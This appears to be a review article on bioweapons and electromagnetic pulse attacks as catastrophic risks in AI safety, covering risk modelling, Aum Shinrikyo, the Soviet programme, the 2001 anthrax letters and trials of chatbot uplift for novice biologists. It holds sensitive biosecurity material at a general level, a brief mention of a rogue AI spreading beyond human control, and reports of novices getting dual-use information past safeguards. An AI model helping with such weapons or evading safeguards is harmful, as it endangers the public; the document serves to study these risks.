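# Bioweapons and electromagnetic pulse attacks as catastrophic risks in AI safety

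## What the two scenarios are and how catastrophic risks are judged

Biological weapons and electromagnetic pulse attacks could each kill a very large number of people. A biological weapon is a toxin or a pathogen, such as a virus or bacterium, that someone releases deliberately to cause disease or death. An electromagnetic pulse, or EMP, is a burst of electromagnetic energy that induces damaging voltages in wires and electronics. Governments have worried about both since the Cold War. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether capable AI systems could enable more people to carry out such attacks or make the attacks worse. They have studied biological weapons far more than EMPs.

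### How each one kills

A bioweapon acts on the body directly, making the people exposed to it ill. If the disease spreads from person to person, a single release could, in principle, cause a worldwide disaster, because the outbreak can travel far from the place of release until immunity, treatment or isolation stops it. Toxins and germs that do not spread between people, such as anthrax, can still kill many where the attacker disperses them, but the number of victims is limited by the amount released.

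An electromagnetic pulse produces voltages that disrupt or destroy electronics and grid equipment, though people on the ground may feel nothing. The kind that could affect a whole country comes from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. This high-altitude pulse (HEMP) has a very fast part, a part similar to lightning, and a slow part. Non-nuclear devices also produce pulses, but over much shorter distances. Deaths come later, because without electricity pumps stop delivering water, food spoils or never arrives, heating fails, and hospitals run out of medicine. These failures take time to cause deaths, and repair crews, emergency generators, stored supplies or outside help can limit the harm at several stages. A two-day blackout is therefore much less dangerous than one that lasts a year. The pulse reaches roughly the region within line of sight of the explosion, at most about a continent,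 and does not spread further.

### Catastrophe, extinction, misuse and uplift

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or breaks down civilisation across the world. Researchers use different death thresholds, so an estimate of the risk means little without its threshold. Extinction risk is the chance of a much more extreme outcome, in which no humans survive. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe by almost any definition, but more than seven billion people would still be alive. To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach isolated communities, and any survivors would have to fail to recover.

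Some authors use a third term, existential catastrophe. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* defines it as humanity irreversibly losing its long-term potential. That includes extinction, but also a permanent worldwide dictatorship, which could happen without any deaths, so a probability of existential catastrophe is not an estimate of how many people would die.

Martin separates misuse, in which human decisions are the main cause of the disaster, from accidents such as a takeover by an AI system with aims of its own. His "misuse" includes wars between states. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with an advisory panel from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses a narrower term, malicious use. Its glossary defines this as using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm intentionally.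 Both terms cover a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen. They exclude attacks by a rogue AI, one that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users, even if it uses the same weapon.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. If 20 out of 100 novices finish a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 30 out of 100 finish it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from marginal risk, which is how much danger releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A model may give a large uplift but add almost no marginal risk if an equally good model is already free to download, or if something other than that task was holding attackers back.

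### How a risk estimate works

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long estimated the risk of rare accidents by breaking them into parts, and a group at the organisation SaferAI has adapted the practice to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat risk as a product: how often someone sets a harmful chain of events in motion, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For attacks they split the first term in two, which gives

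expected deaths per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × deaths per success

where "actors" means people or groups both able and willing to try. The analyst fills in the formula first for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, then again with AI, and compares the results. The numbers below are invented and describe no real weapon.

| Case | Actors | Attempts per actor per year | Chance of success | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year |
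|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| AI brings in more actors | 20 | 0.1 | 1% | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| AI improves their odds | 10 | 0.1 | 3% | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| AI makes the weapon worse | 10 | 0.1 | 1% | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| All three changes | 20 | 0.1 | 3% | 200,000 | 12,000 |

Because the factors multiply, three moderate changes together raise the total twelvefold. SaferAI's companion study of computer crime, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), calls similar effects volume uplift (more attacks), efficacy uplift (a better chance of success), and target uplift (the ability to attack larger and better defended victims).

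Much of the disagreement about biological weapons concerns the first factor. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives the simplest form of the argument: the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make the pathogen, and AI assistants could multiply both by orders of magnitude. The risk grows in proportion only if the newcomers are as willing and competent as the people who already had those skills and access. If 90 novices, each with a one in ten thousand chance of success, are added to the first row of the table, the number of actors rises tenfold but expected deaths rise only from 1,000 to 1,090. Bengio and colleagues describe it as an open question whether AI mainly enables people with little prior knowledge or mainly makes existing experts more efficient.

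An attacker has to complete a series of steps, so the chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each one. Five steps with a 40% chance each give about a 1% chance overall. If AI raises one of them to 80%, the total doubles; if it raises all five, the total rises to about 33%. But if four of the steps were nearly certain from the start and the fifth, which required skilled handwork, had a 1% chance, help with the other four would barely change the total. Experts who doubt that chatbots have made biological attacks much easier reason this way. According to Bengio and colleagues, they point to the difficulty of acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures.

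An average also doesn't show how severe a single event could be. One attack per century that kills 100,000 people averages 1,000 deaths a year, and so does a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an attack that kills a billion, but only the second could be a global catastrophe. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for a range on each factor instead of a single number. They then run simulations that draw from those ranges many thousands of times, producing a spread of outcomes that includes rare, catastrophic ones. They intend the method for biological weapons too, but have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, where incidents are common and harm is measured in money.

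### The place of the two weapons in overviews of AI risk

The literature on catastrophic AI risk commonly covers biological misuse. The International AI Safety Report has a section on biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with bioterrorism. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, lists chemical and biological misuse among AI's dangerous capabilities because AI could help non-experts create existing weapons and experts create more novel ones. 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse*, written for people choosing a career, names bioweapons as the new destructive technology that most concerns the organisation. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an international group of experts warned in April 2026 that AI's growing skill at tasks such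 as pathogen design was lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

Electromagnetic pulses are nearly absent from the AI risk sources cited here. The International AI Safety Report has no entry for them in its table of contents or glossary. 80,000 Hours goes from bioweapons to cyberweapons and then to technologies not yet invented. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives bioweapons and cyberattacks as its two examples of what bad actors might do with AI. Martin discusses eight weapons technologies that advanced AI could enhance, including autonomous drones, nanoweapons and orbital weapons. Pulses are not on the list, although "advanced nuclear arms" comes close. Grace and colleagues (2024), in a survey reported by 80,000 Hours, asked 1,345 AI researchers about eleven worrying scenarios.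 In one, AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 73% of respondents called this a substantial or extreme concern. None of the scenarios mentioned pulses or the power grid.

The parts of an electromagnetic pulse attack appear separately in *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on how to analyse AI risks that have no precedent. It offers four illustrative classes of catastrophe. One is biological, another is the manipulation or coordinated failure of power generation and grids, and a third includes unauthorised control of nuclear arsenals. The paper therefore covers both the blackout and the weapon that could cause it, but does not connect them. The pulse itself is a main subject of *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. It examines the pulse as a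 defence that humans might use against an AI system that had spread around the world, alongside shutting down the internet and deploying specialised AI tools.

This imbalance probably has more to do with AI than with the size of the possible harm. Martin is concerned about bioweapons and cyberattacks in the near term because of their software-focused capabilities, their potential for damage and the falling barriers to their spread. A wide-area pulse requires a nuclear warhead and a means of lifting it to a great height. Only a few states have this hardware, and a chatbot's advice does not supply it. The usual risk categories also fit a pathogen better. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as misuse with a direct pathway to harm, whereas a pulse kills indirectly, through several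 intermediate steps. These differences mean that the evidence about pulses comes mostly from physicists, grid engineers and defence analysts, who seldom had AI in mind. They do not settle how many people a long national blackout would kill.

### Four questions for every case

Judging the risk from either weapon requires answering the same four questions: who could carry out an attack, what AI adds, how large the harm could be, and what kind of evidence supports the answers.

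The first question is whether anyone has both the ability and the will to carry out an attack. Many trained biologists have relevant skills, but almost none of them want to start an epidemic, while some groups have wanted mass death but lacked the skills. Only a handful of governments can carry out a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse attack, and they have to consider retaliation. AI's uplift, meaning how much it adds to an attacker's ability, depends on whom it helps and with which step. AI can also help an attacker cause the same harm without a pulse, for example by breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Claims about different levels of harm need separate evidence, since evidence for a deadly regional disaster is not enough to establish a risk of global catastrophe, much less extinction.

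The evidence on these risks varies in strength. Past weapons programmes show what real groups achieved with older technology. Experiments with AI models are recent and controlled, but the law and the danger of publishing the results keep researchers from testing work on actual bioweapons. Researchers instead use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, as Bengio and colleagues describe. Much of the data on state actors is classified. Nuclear tests measured actual pulses, but the electrical equipment exposed to them was that of the time. Calculations about a modern grid depend on assumptions about which parts would break and how soon crews could replace them. Scores like Martin's are among the weakest evidence. He rates scenarios from 1 to 10 for likelihood and for the chance of existential catastrophe, and he says the ratings rest on initial intuition, not rigorous analysis.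 Such scores can help researchers decide what to study next, but they can't be used as measurements.

Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. This record is much better evidence against frequent success than against rare success. If there were one attempt a year with a 10% chance of success, the probability of thirty years without a successful attack would be about 4%. With a 1% chance of success, it would be about 74%. Almost all of the record also predates capable AI models.

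## Aum Shinrikyo and earlier biological weapons programmes

Very few groups outside governments have tried to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known non-state efforts to make such a weapon and spread it through the air. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, made the first in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members and a great deal of money, but its biological weapons seem to have harmed nobody. The second killed five people in 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to American media offices and politicians. The FBI attributes those letters to one trained scientist. Al-Qaida also spent several years seeking the knowledge and means to produce biological agents, according to the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, but no known attack followed.

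### How Aum Shinrikyo failed

Shoko Asahara founded Aum in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. The Los Angeles Times (2001) put its reported assets at more than $1 billion. Asahara first taught that an apocalypse was coming and that his followers could avert it. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek dates the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won almost no votes.

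The most detailed account of the weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them closely about biology, because the cult's chemical weapons had killed people and its biological ones had not. The interviews began in 2008, well over a decade after the events, and rely on old memories and prisoners' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how the cult worked than of exactly what it produced.

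Aum concentrated on botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and on anthrax. In 1990 members sprayed what they believed was the toxin from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill and the police noticed nothing. In 1993 the cult released supposed anthrax in Tokyo, at first from the roof of its own building. Neighbours complained of the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Members who had inhaled the material reported no ill effects.

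Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a form of either bacterium that could make people ill. He also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to cause it. Even with a dangerous strain, Aum would have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed its own members, and would have sickened few if any outsiders with its crude methods of release.

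Aum's biological work struggled partly because Seiichi Endo, who led it, had little practice with bacteria. He had studied veterinary medicine and then virology. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as saying, when he presented the study, that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

Aum Shinrikyo's organisation also hampered its weapons work. Asahara's closest followers ran the projects and even drove the trucks, and they exaggerated their progress to please him. Cult members were easily distracted, and also looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines. They released their botulinum product even though it had shown no toxic effect in tests on mice.

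Secrecy slowed Aum's work and limited its access to materials. The cult avoided established collections that supply bacteria to laboratories, apparently because it feared that investigators could trace a purchase. In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The cult then expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. Danzig's team found Japanese law enforcement "remarkably lax", but its occasional actions led the cult to shelve the programmes several times.

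Aum then succeeded with sarin, a chemical nerve agent. A trained chemist could follow known instructions, and the equipment was openly sold. The cult's attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about 20 people and made thousands ill. Fox News' *Study*, a press report on Danzig's findings, quotes his team's rule of thumb that makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. Aum's biologists, however, had years and still failed.

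Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their effort. Aum nevertheless kept trying through years of failure until it found a weapon that worked. Danzig therefore compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many harmless trigger pulls can come before the one that fires.

### The Soviet programme and the treaty it broke

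The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme from 1928 until at least 1992. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated that any nation has undertaken. Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the programme's later phase. The Federation of American Scientists elsewhere puts peak staff at 25,000 to 32,000, while other counts reach about 65,000 with support staff. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the systems to deliver them, though those systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska.

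Neither botulism nor anthrax spreads from person to person, so even a competent Aum could not have started a pandemic with them. The Soviet military did have contagious agents. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists smallpox and plague among the programme's early weapons. The known casualties come from accidents, so there is little evidence of what these weapons could do. Zilinskas describes how anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and the wind carried them over parts of the city and six villages beyond it. More than 60 people died. In 1937, a researcher who had unknowingly caught plague at work travelled to Moscow and infected two others. All three died, but health officials acted quickly and the disease spread no further. A deliberate attack could be harder to contain because it could start with many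 more cases in many places at once.

Even the Soviet Union, a superpower, found biological weapons hard to develop. Zilinskas reports a programme scientist's claim that results in the late 1960s were so poor that military commanders considered closing the programme. He gives two probable reasons. Senior officers had come to prefer nuclear weapons, and Stalin and Khrushchev had for decades backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose doctrines displaced genetics. As a result, the country had few biologists who understood the new molecular methods. The programme expanded greatly in the 1970s to catch up through genetic engineering, but Leitenberg notes that nearly two decades later the stockpiles still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified.

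This expansion broke international law. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972 and in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring and transferring biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research and allowed on-site inspections of compliance, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet leadership had approved the expansion at the end of 1971, months before the signing, and concealed the programme until the director of a major weapons laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, but talks on access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

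Western knowledge of the Soviet programme comes largely from interviews, including about a dozen with its former scientists, because the official archives remain closed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history, could not establish whom the weapons were meant for or in what circumstances Moscow would have used them. The programme is therefore good evidence that a determined state can build such weapons in secret, but it offers little evidence of how willing states are to use them.

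### The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department closed the case and concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at an army laboratory (Taylor, 2008, *Remarks Prepared for Delivery by U.S. Attorney Jeffrey Taylor*). He died of an overdose in July 2008, when he was the sole suspect, so no court tested the case against him. The investigation involved 25 to 30 full-time investigators and more than 10,000 witness interviews on six continents.

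The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the science. Its committee agreed that the letters contained a particular laboratory strain of anthrax, and that their spores shared genetic features with those in a flask at Ivins's laboratory. It also found that investigators had not fully explored other explanations for the match. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the scientific evidence was not enough by itself to show where the anthrax came from. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt and did not see classified material, so its doubts apply only to the laboratory evidence, not to the rest of the FBI's case.

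If the FBI is right, one insider, Ivins, produced lethal anthrax by himself, which Aum Shinrikyo failed to do despite its wealth. He already had the training, a workplace equipped for anthrax, and a legitimate reason to handle it, and he had no team to manage or keep quiet. Even with these advantages, the letters fell far short of mass killing. KPBS (2011), a San Diego broadcaster, reported that the review committee also disputed the FBI's claim that only Ivins had the knowledge needed to prepare the spores. If the committee is right, more people had the skill to carry out such an attack.

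### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, developed the best-known explanation of why money and scientific information so often fail to produce a weapon. In the article *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) disputes the common belief that knowledge of bioweapons passes easily from one group to another. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as recognising by sight when a culture is about to fail.

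Biology depends on such skill more than most engineering does, because living organisms react to small differences in their surroundings and handling. The book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015) draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. It concludes that development is slow and expensive and rarely meets expectations, however much a programme spends.

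She adds that expertise is not enough either. People with different skills have to work together, pass on what they learn and admit mistakes, which depends on management and workplace atmosphere. Secrecy interferes with all of this, since a covert group can't consult outsiders and often keeps its own members from talking to one another. She finds the same constraints in large state programmes, South Africa's smaller one and Aum. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, similarly finds that a weapon capable of mass casualties required skills that were not readily available and lay in the accumulated experience of the plant's workers.

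Aum's history fits this account closely, but the Soviet case fits it less well. Political control of science held the Soviet programme back, yet the state still ended up with tested weapons and vast production capacity, so a government with decades to work can overcome these barriers. The account may also suffer from hindsight, since bad management is easy to find in any failed project and some successful projects were probably just as chaotic.

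### Why past failures may mislead

Critics reply that the technology has changed. Danzig himself said in 2011 that synthetic biology, which lets scientists build organisms from designed genetic material, had raised the risk of small groups making weapons that could kill thousands. Laboratory work that once required a specialist's skill can now often be done with a standard kit or bought as a service, and prices have fallen. *Bioweapons proliferation*, another study of the Kazakh plant, warns that existing ideas of tacit knowledge are too weak to assess the threat from a technology that keeps advancing and spreading. Some researchers would even drop the presumption that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.

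In a podcast interview summarised by George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that new technologies and AI do not remove the barrier, because they create new problems that take new expertise to solve. This is plausible for tools at the research frontier but less convincing for mature ones, since standard kits are designed to let less skilled people get reliable results.

Critics also object that a handful of failed attempts is weak evidence about the next one, just as years without an attack cannot rule out a rare success. Bleek warns against generalising from a cult as odd as Aum. Other failures may also have gone unnoticed, since Aum released its supposed anthrax in a residential district and nobody recognised the attempt for about two years. If so, attempts are more common, and on average less likely to succeed, than the known cases suggest.

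Alarming forecasts have also been poor evidence. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes predictions by senior American figures that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum's attacks, no biological attack by terrorists had caused mass casualties.

The reasons for Aum's failure are more informative than a count of failures. Cheaper equipment would not have stopped its leaders from flattering Asahara. But some of its other weaknesses were gaps in knowledge, which a chatbot could help fill.

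### What a chatbot could and could not change

A chatbot could in principle lower the barriers caused by a lack of knowledge. It can explain an unfamiliar field, help interpret a disappointing result, and point out that a plan is unrealistic. A secretive group would otherwise need to recruit an experienced colleague, who might inform on it. A chatbot could also save time. Danzig and colleagues stress that terrorists learn by trial and error and that each extra month exposes them to discovery, so a group that learned faster would get more attempts before it was caught.

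Tacit knowledge is harder for a model to convey. A model can put some of an expert's know-how into words, and it may be able to comment on a photograph or a description of what went wrong, but the user still has to do the work and notice what is worth reporting. Researchers have begun running experiments with novices in real laboratories to test how far such advice substitutes for practice.

A chatbot can do little about the other barriers. Its advice does not supply controlled materials or a suitable laboratory, protect careless workers from infection, or stop neighbours from complaining about a smell. It can draft a sensible plan, but it cannot make leaders accept bad news, and Aum's leaders had already ignored the results of their own tests on mice. A chatbot would also have added little in the other two cases, because the Soviet state employed thousands of specialists and the scientist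 whom the FBI blamed for the letters had worked with anthrax for years. A group like Aum, with money, patience and a wish to kill but little skill, would gain the most from a chatbot, but its members would still have to obtain the organism and handle it themselves.

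## Trials of whether chatbots help novices with biology

Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a chatbot and the internet with similar people who have only the internet. The first studies tested whether people could find information or write a plan. Laboratory trials came later because they take months to organise and run.

In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chatbots gave the students dual-use information, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, but that the exercise had no control group. Without a second class limited to search engines, nobody could tell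 how much of this information the students would have found without chatbots.

In a 2024 trial, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. Experts scored how workable the plans were. According to Gupta and colleagues, the P value for the difference was 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in 64% of such trials. The teams used public models from summer 2023, whose refusals hindered them.

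OpenAI ran a larger study the same year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Some participants used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, which made their results stronger evidence. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these effects were not statistically significant. These studies settled little, because participants only had to write answers and the models are now long out of date.

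### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, reported a pilot study of practical skill. Ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab attempted a standard exercise with common laboratory bacteria. Some had only the internet, while the others could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The results favoured the group with o1 but were not statistically significant, and the trial was probably too small to produce firmer evidence. For example, if each group had five members and seven of the ten people succeeded, all five chatbot users would be among the seven about one time in twelve even if the chatbot made no difference.

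*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the only large trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half were studying biological subjects.

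The organisers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals were less likely to hide what the models could do. Everyone received four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

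Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Three formed the core of the procedure: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team registered its main measure of success in advance so that it could not switch to a more favourable one afterwards.

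That measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Almost everyone had expected novices to do better. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success without LLMs and 40% with them. Superforecasters were closest, with 8% and 16%. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people.

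| Completed all three core tasks | LLMs and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 31 (40.4%) | 14 (18.8%) |
| Median of all forecasters | 21 (27%) | 9 (12%) |
| Actual result | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

### Why nine successes settle so little

With only nine successes across both groups, the result depends heavily on luck. One more success in the LLM group would have made the two success rates almost equal, and three more would have made the LLM group's rate nearly 40% higher than the other group's. If everyone in the trial had the same 6% chance of finishing, chance alone would typically move each group's count up or down by about two.

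Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio between the two success rates at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with LLMs cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be, or multiplying it by about 2.6. The team calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

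The result is better evidence against a very large effect. If LLMs had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in that group should have finished, but only four did.

More people completed the individual tasks, so those results are more informative. In the cell-growing task, 53 of the 77 LLM users succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 others. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (51 of 64 against 40 of 64) and statistically significant. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding dropouts can make randomly assigned groups differ, and one significant result among several comparisons could be due to chance. LLM users also completed this task about six days sooner.

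More than half of the novices in the internet-only group grew cells successfully, with no mentor and no AI. The task requires sterile technique and the ability to tell whether cells are healthy, both of which people usually learn from a mentor. Tacit knowledge, which Aum Shinrikyo's biologists may have lacked, was a lower barrier in this task than the organisers had expected.

The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that LLM access makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model gives about an 85% probability that LLMs help at all. Because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and the team chose this analysis after seeing the main result, the estimate is more a reason to run another trial than a finding. For completing the core sequence, the same model's estimate is only 1.32, again with an interval that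 includes no effect, which is well below the nearly threefold gain suggested by multiplying 1.42 across three tasks.

LLM users also got further before they failed. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the LLM group succeeded. This could matter because someone who fails near the end may succeed with a few more months, but it could mean little if the last steps are the ones that require skill.

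### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

LLM users sent an average of 23 prompts a day, so low usage does not explain their failures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Between the second and eighth weeks, LLM users became less confident that the models were helping, while participants without access became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them. The heaviest LLM users were no more likely than lighter users to succeed at growing cells.

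Bad advice from the LLMs was part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The models did reasonably well at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but badly at the DNA task, where they had to analyse sequences and recommend materials. LLM users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones.

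Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tried to separate failures caused by bad advice from those caused by poor laboratory technique. The researchers, from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis of the DNA task, 56 people in the LLM group had requested the correct materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on stage. The notebooks showed that many had ordered the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

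The correction changes what the trial implies about newer models. A chatbot can't easily make up for a lack of practical skill, but a later model can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. However, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still did not finish. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the other participants. If so, fewer than 41% of the others would have finished, even with perfect advice.

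SecureBio's *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion. It argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience, since the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial's cell-growing results give this argument some support. Its results on the core sequence give much less, since more than 90% of people in each group failed to complete it.

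The trial is hard to compare with a real attempt because some of its conditions made the work easier and others made it harder. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to arrange in secret. It also simplified some tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. But participants had only 39 four-hour sessions, could not ask another person for help, and were not allowed to study between sessions. Some participants also did not make full use of the models; 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could comment on images.

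### Large gains on written and computer tasks

The laboratory result surprised people partly because models had been doing so well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models with one another and with people. The best known in this area is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about troubleshooting experiments that have gone wrong. It excludes explicitly hazardous material. A typical question lists several statements, and the person or model scores only by picking every true one and no false ones.

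Three dozen leading virologists averaged 22% on portions of the test suited to their own specialties, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts in early 2025, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. By 2026, models that anyone can download had also outperformed the experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives scores for 13 such models on the questions that need no images; the best reached 56%, against 21% for experts. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026 and found that it beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's question-and-answer tests.

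Even when a model scores highly, a novice still has to get the knowledge out of it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether novices could do this, using tasks done on computers instead of in a laboratory. The tasks came from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with LLMs and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one long computer task each, either with LLMs or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

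Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts using the internet. Almost 90% of the novices with LLMs reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite safeguards.

The fourfold figure has several limitations. Only ten people took the written tests, so their individual habits and abilities strongly affect the result, even though each answered many questions. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which most novices lack. Everyone knew whether they had an LLM, and those without one may have tried less hard. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time, so the novices' win over them is less impressive than it appears.

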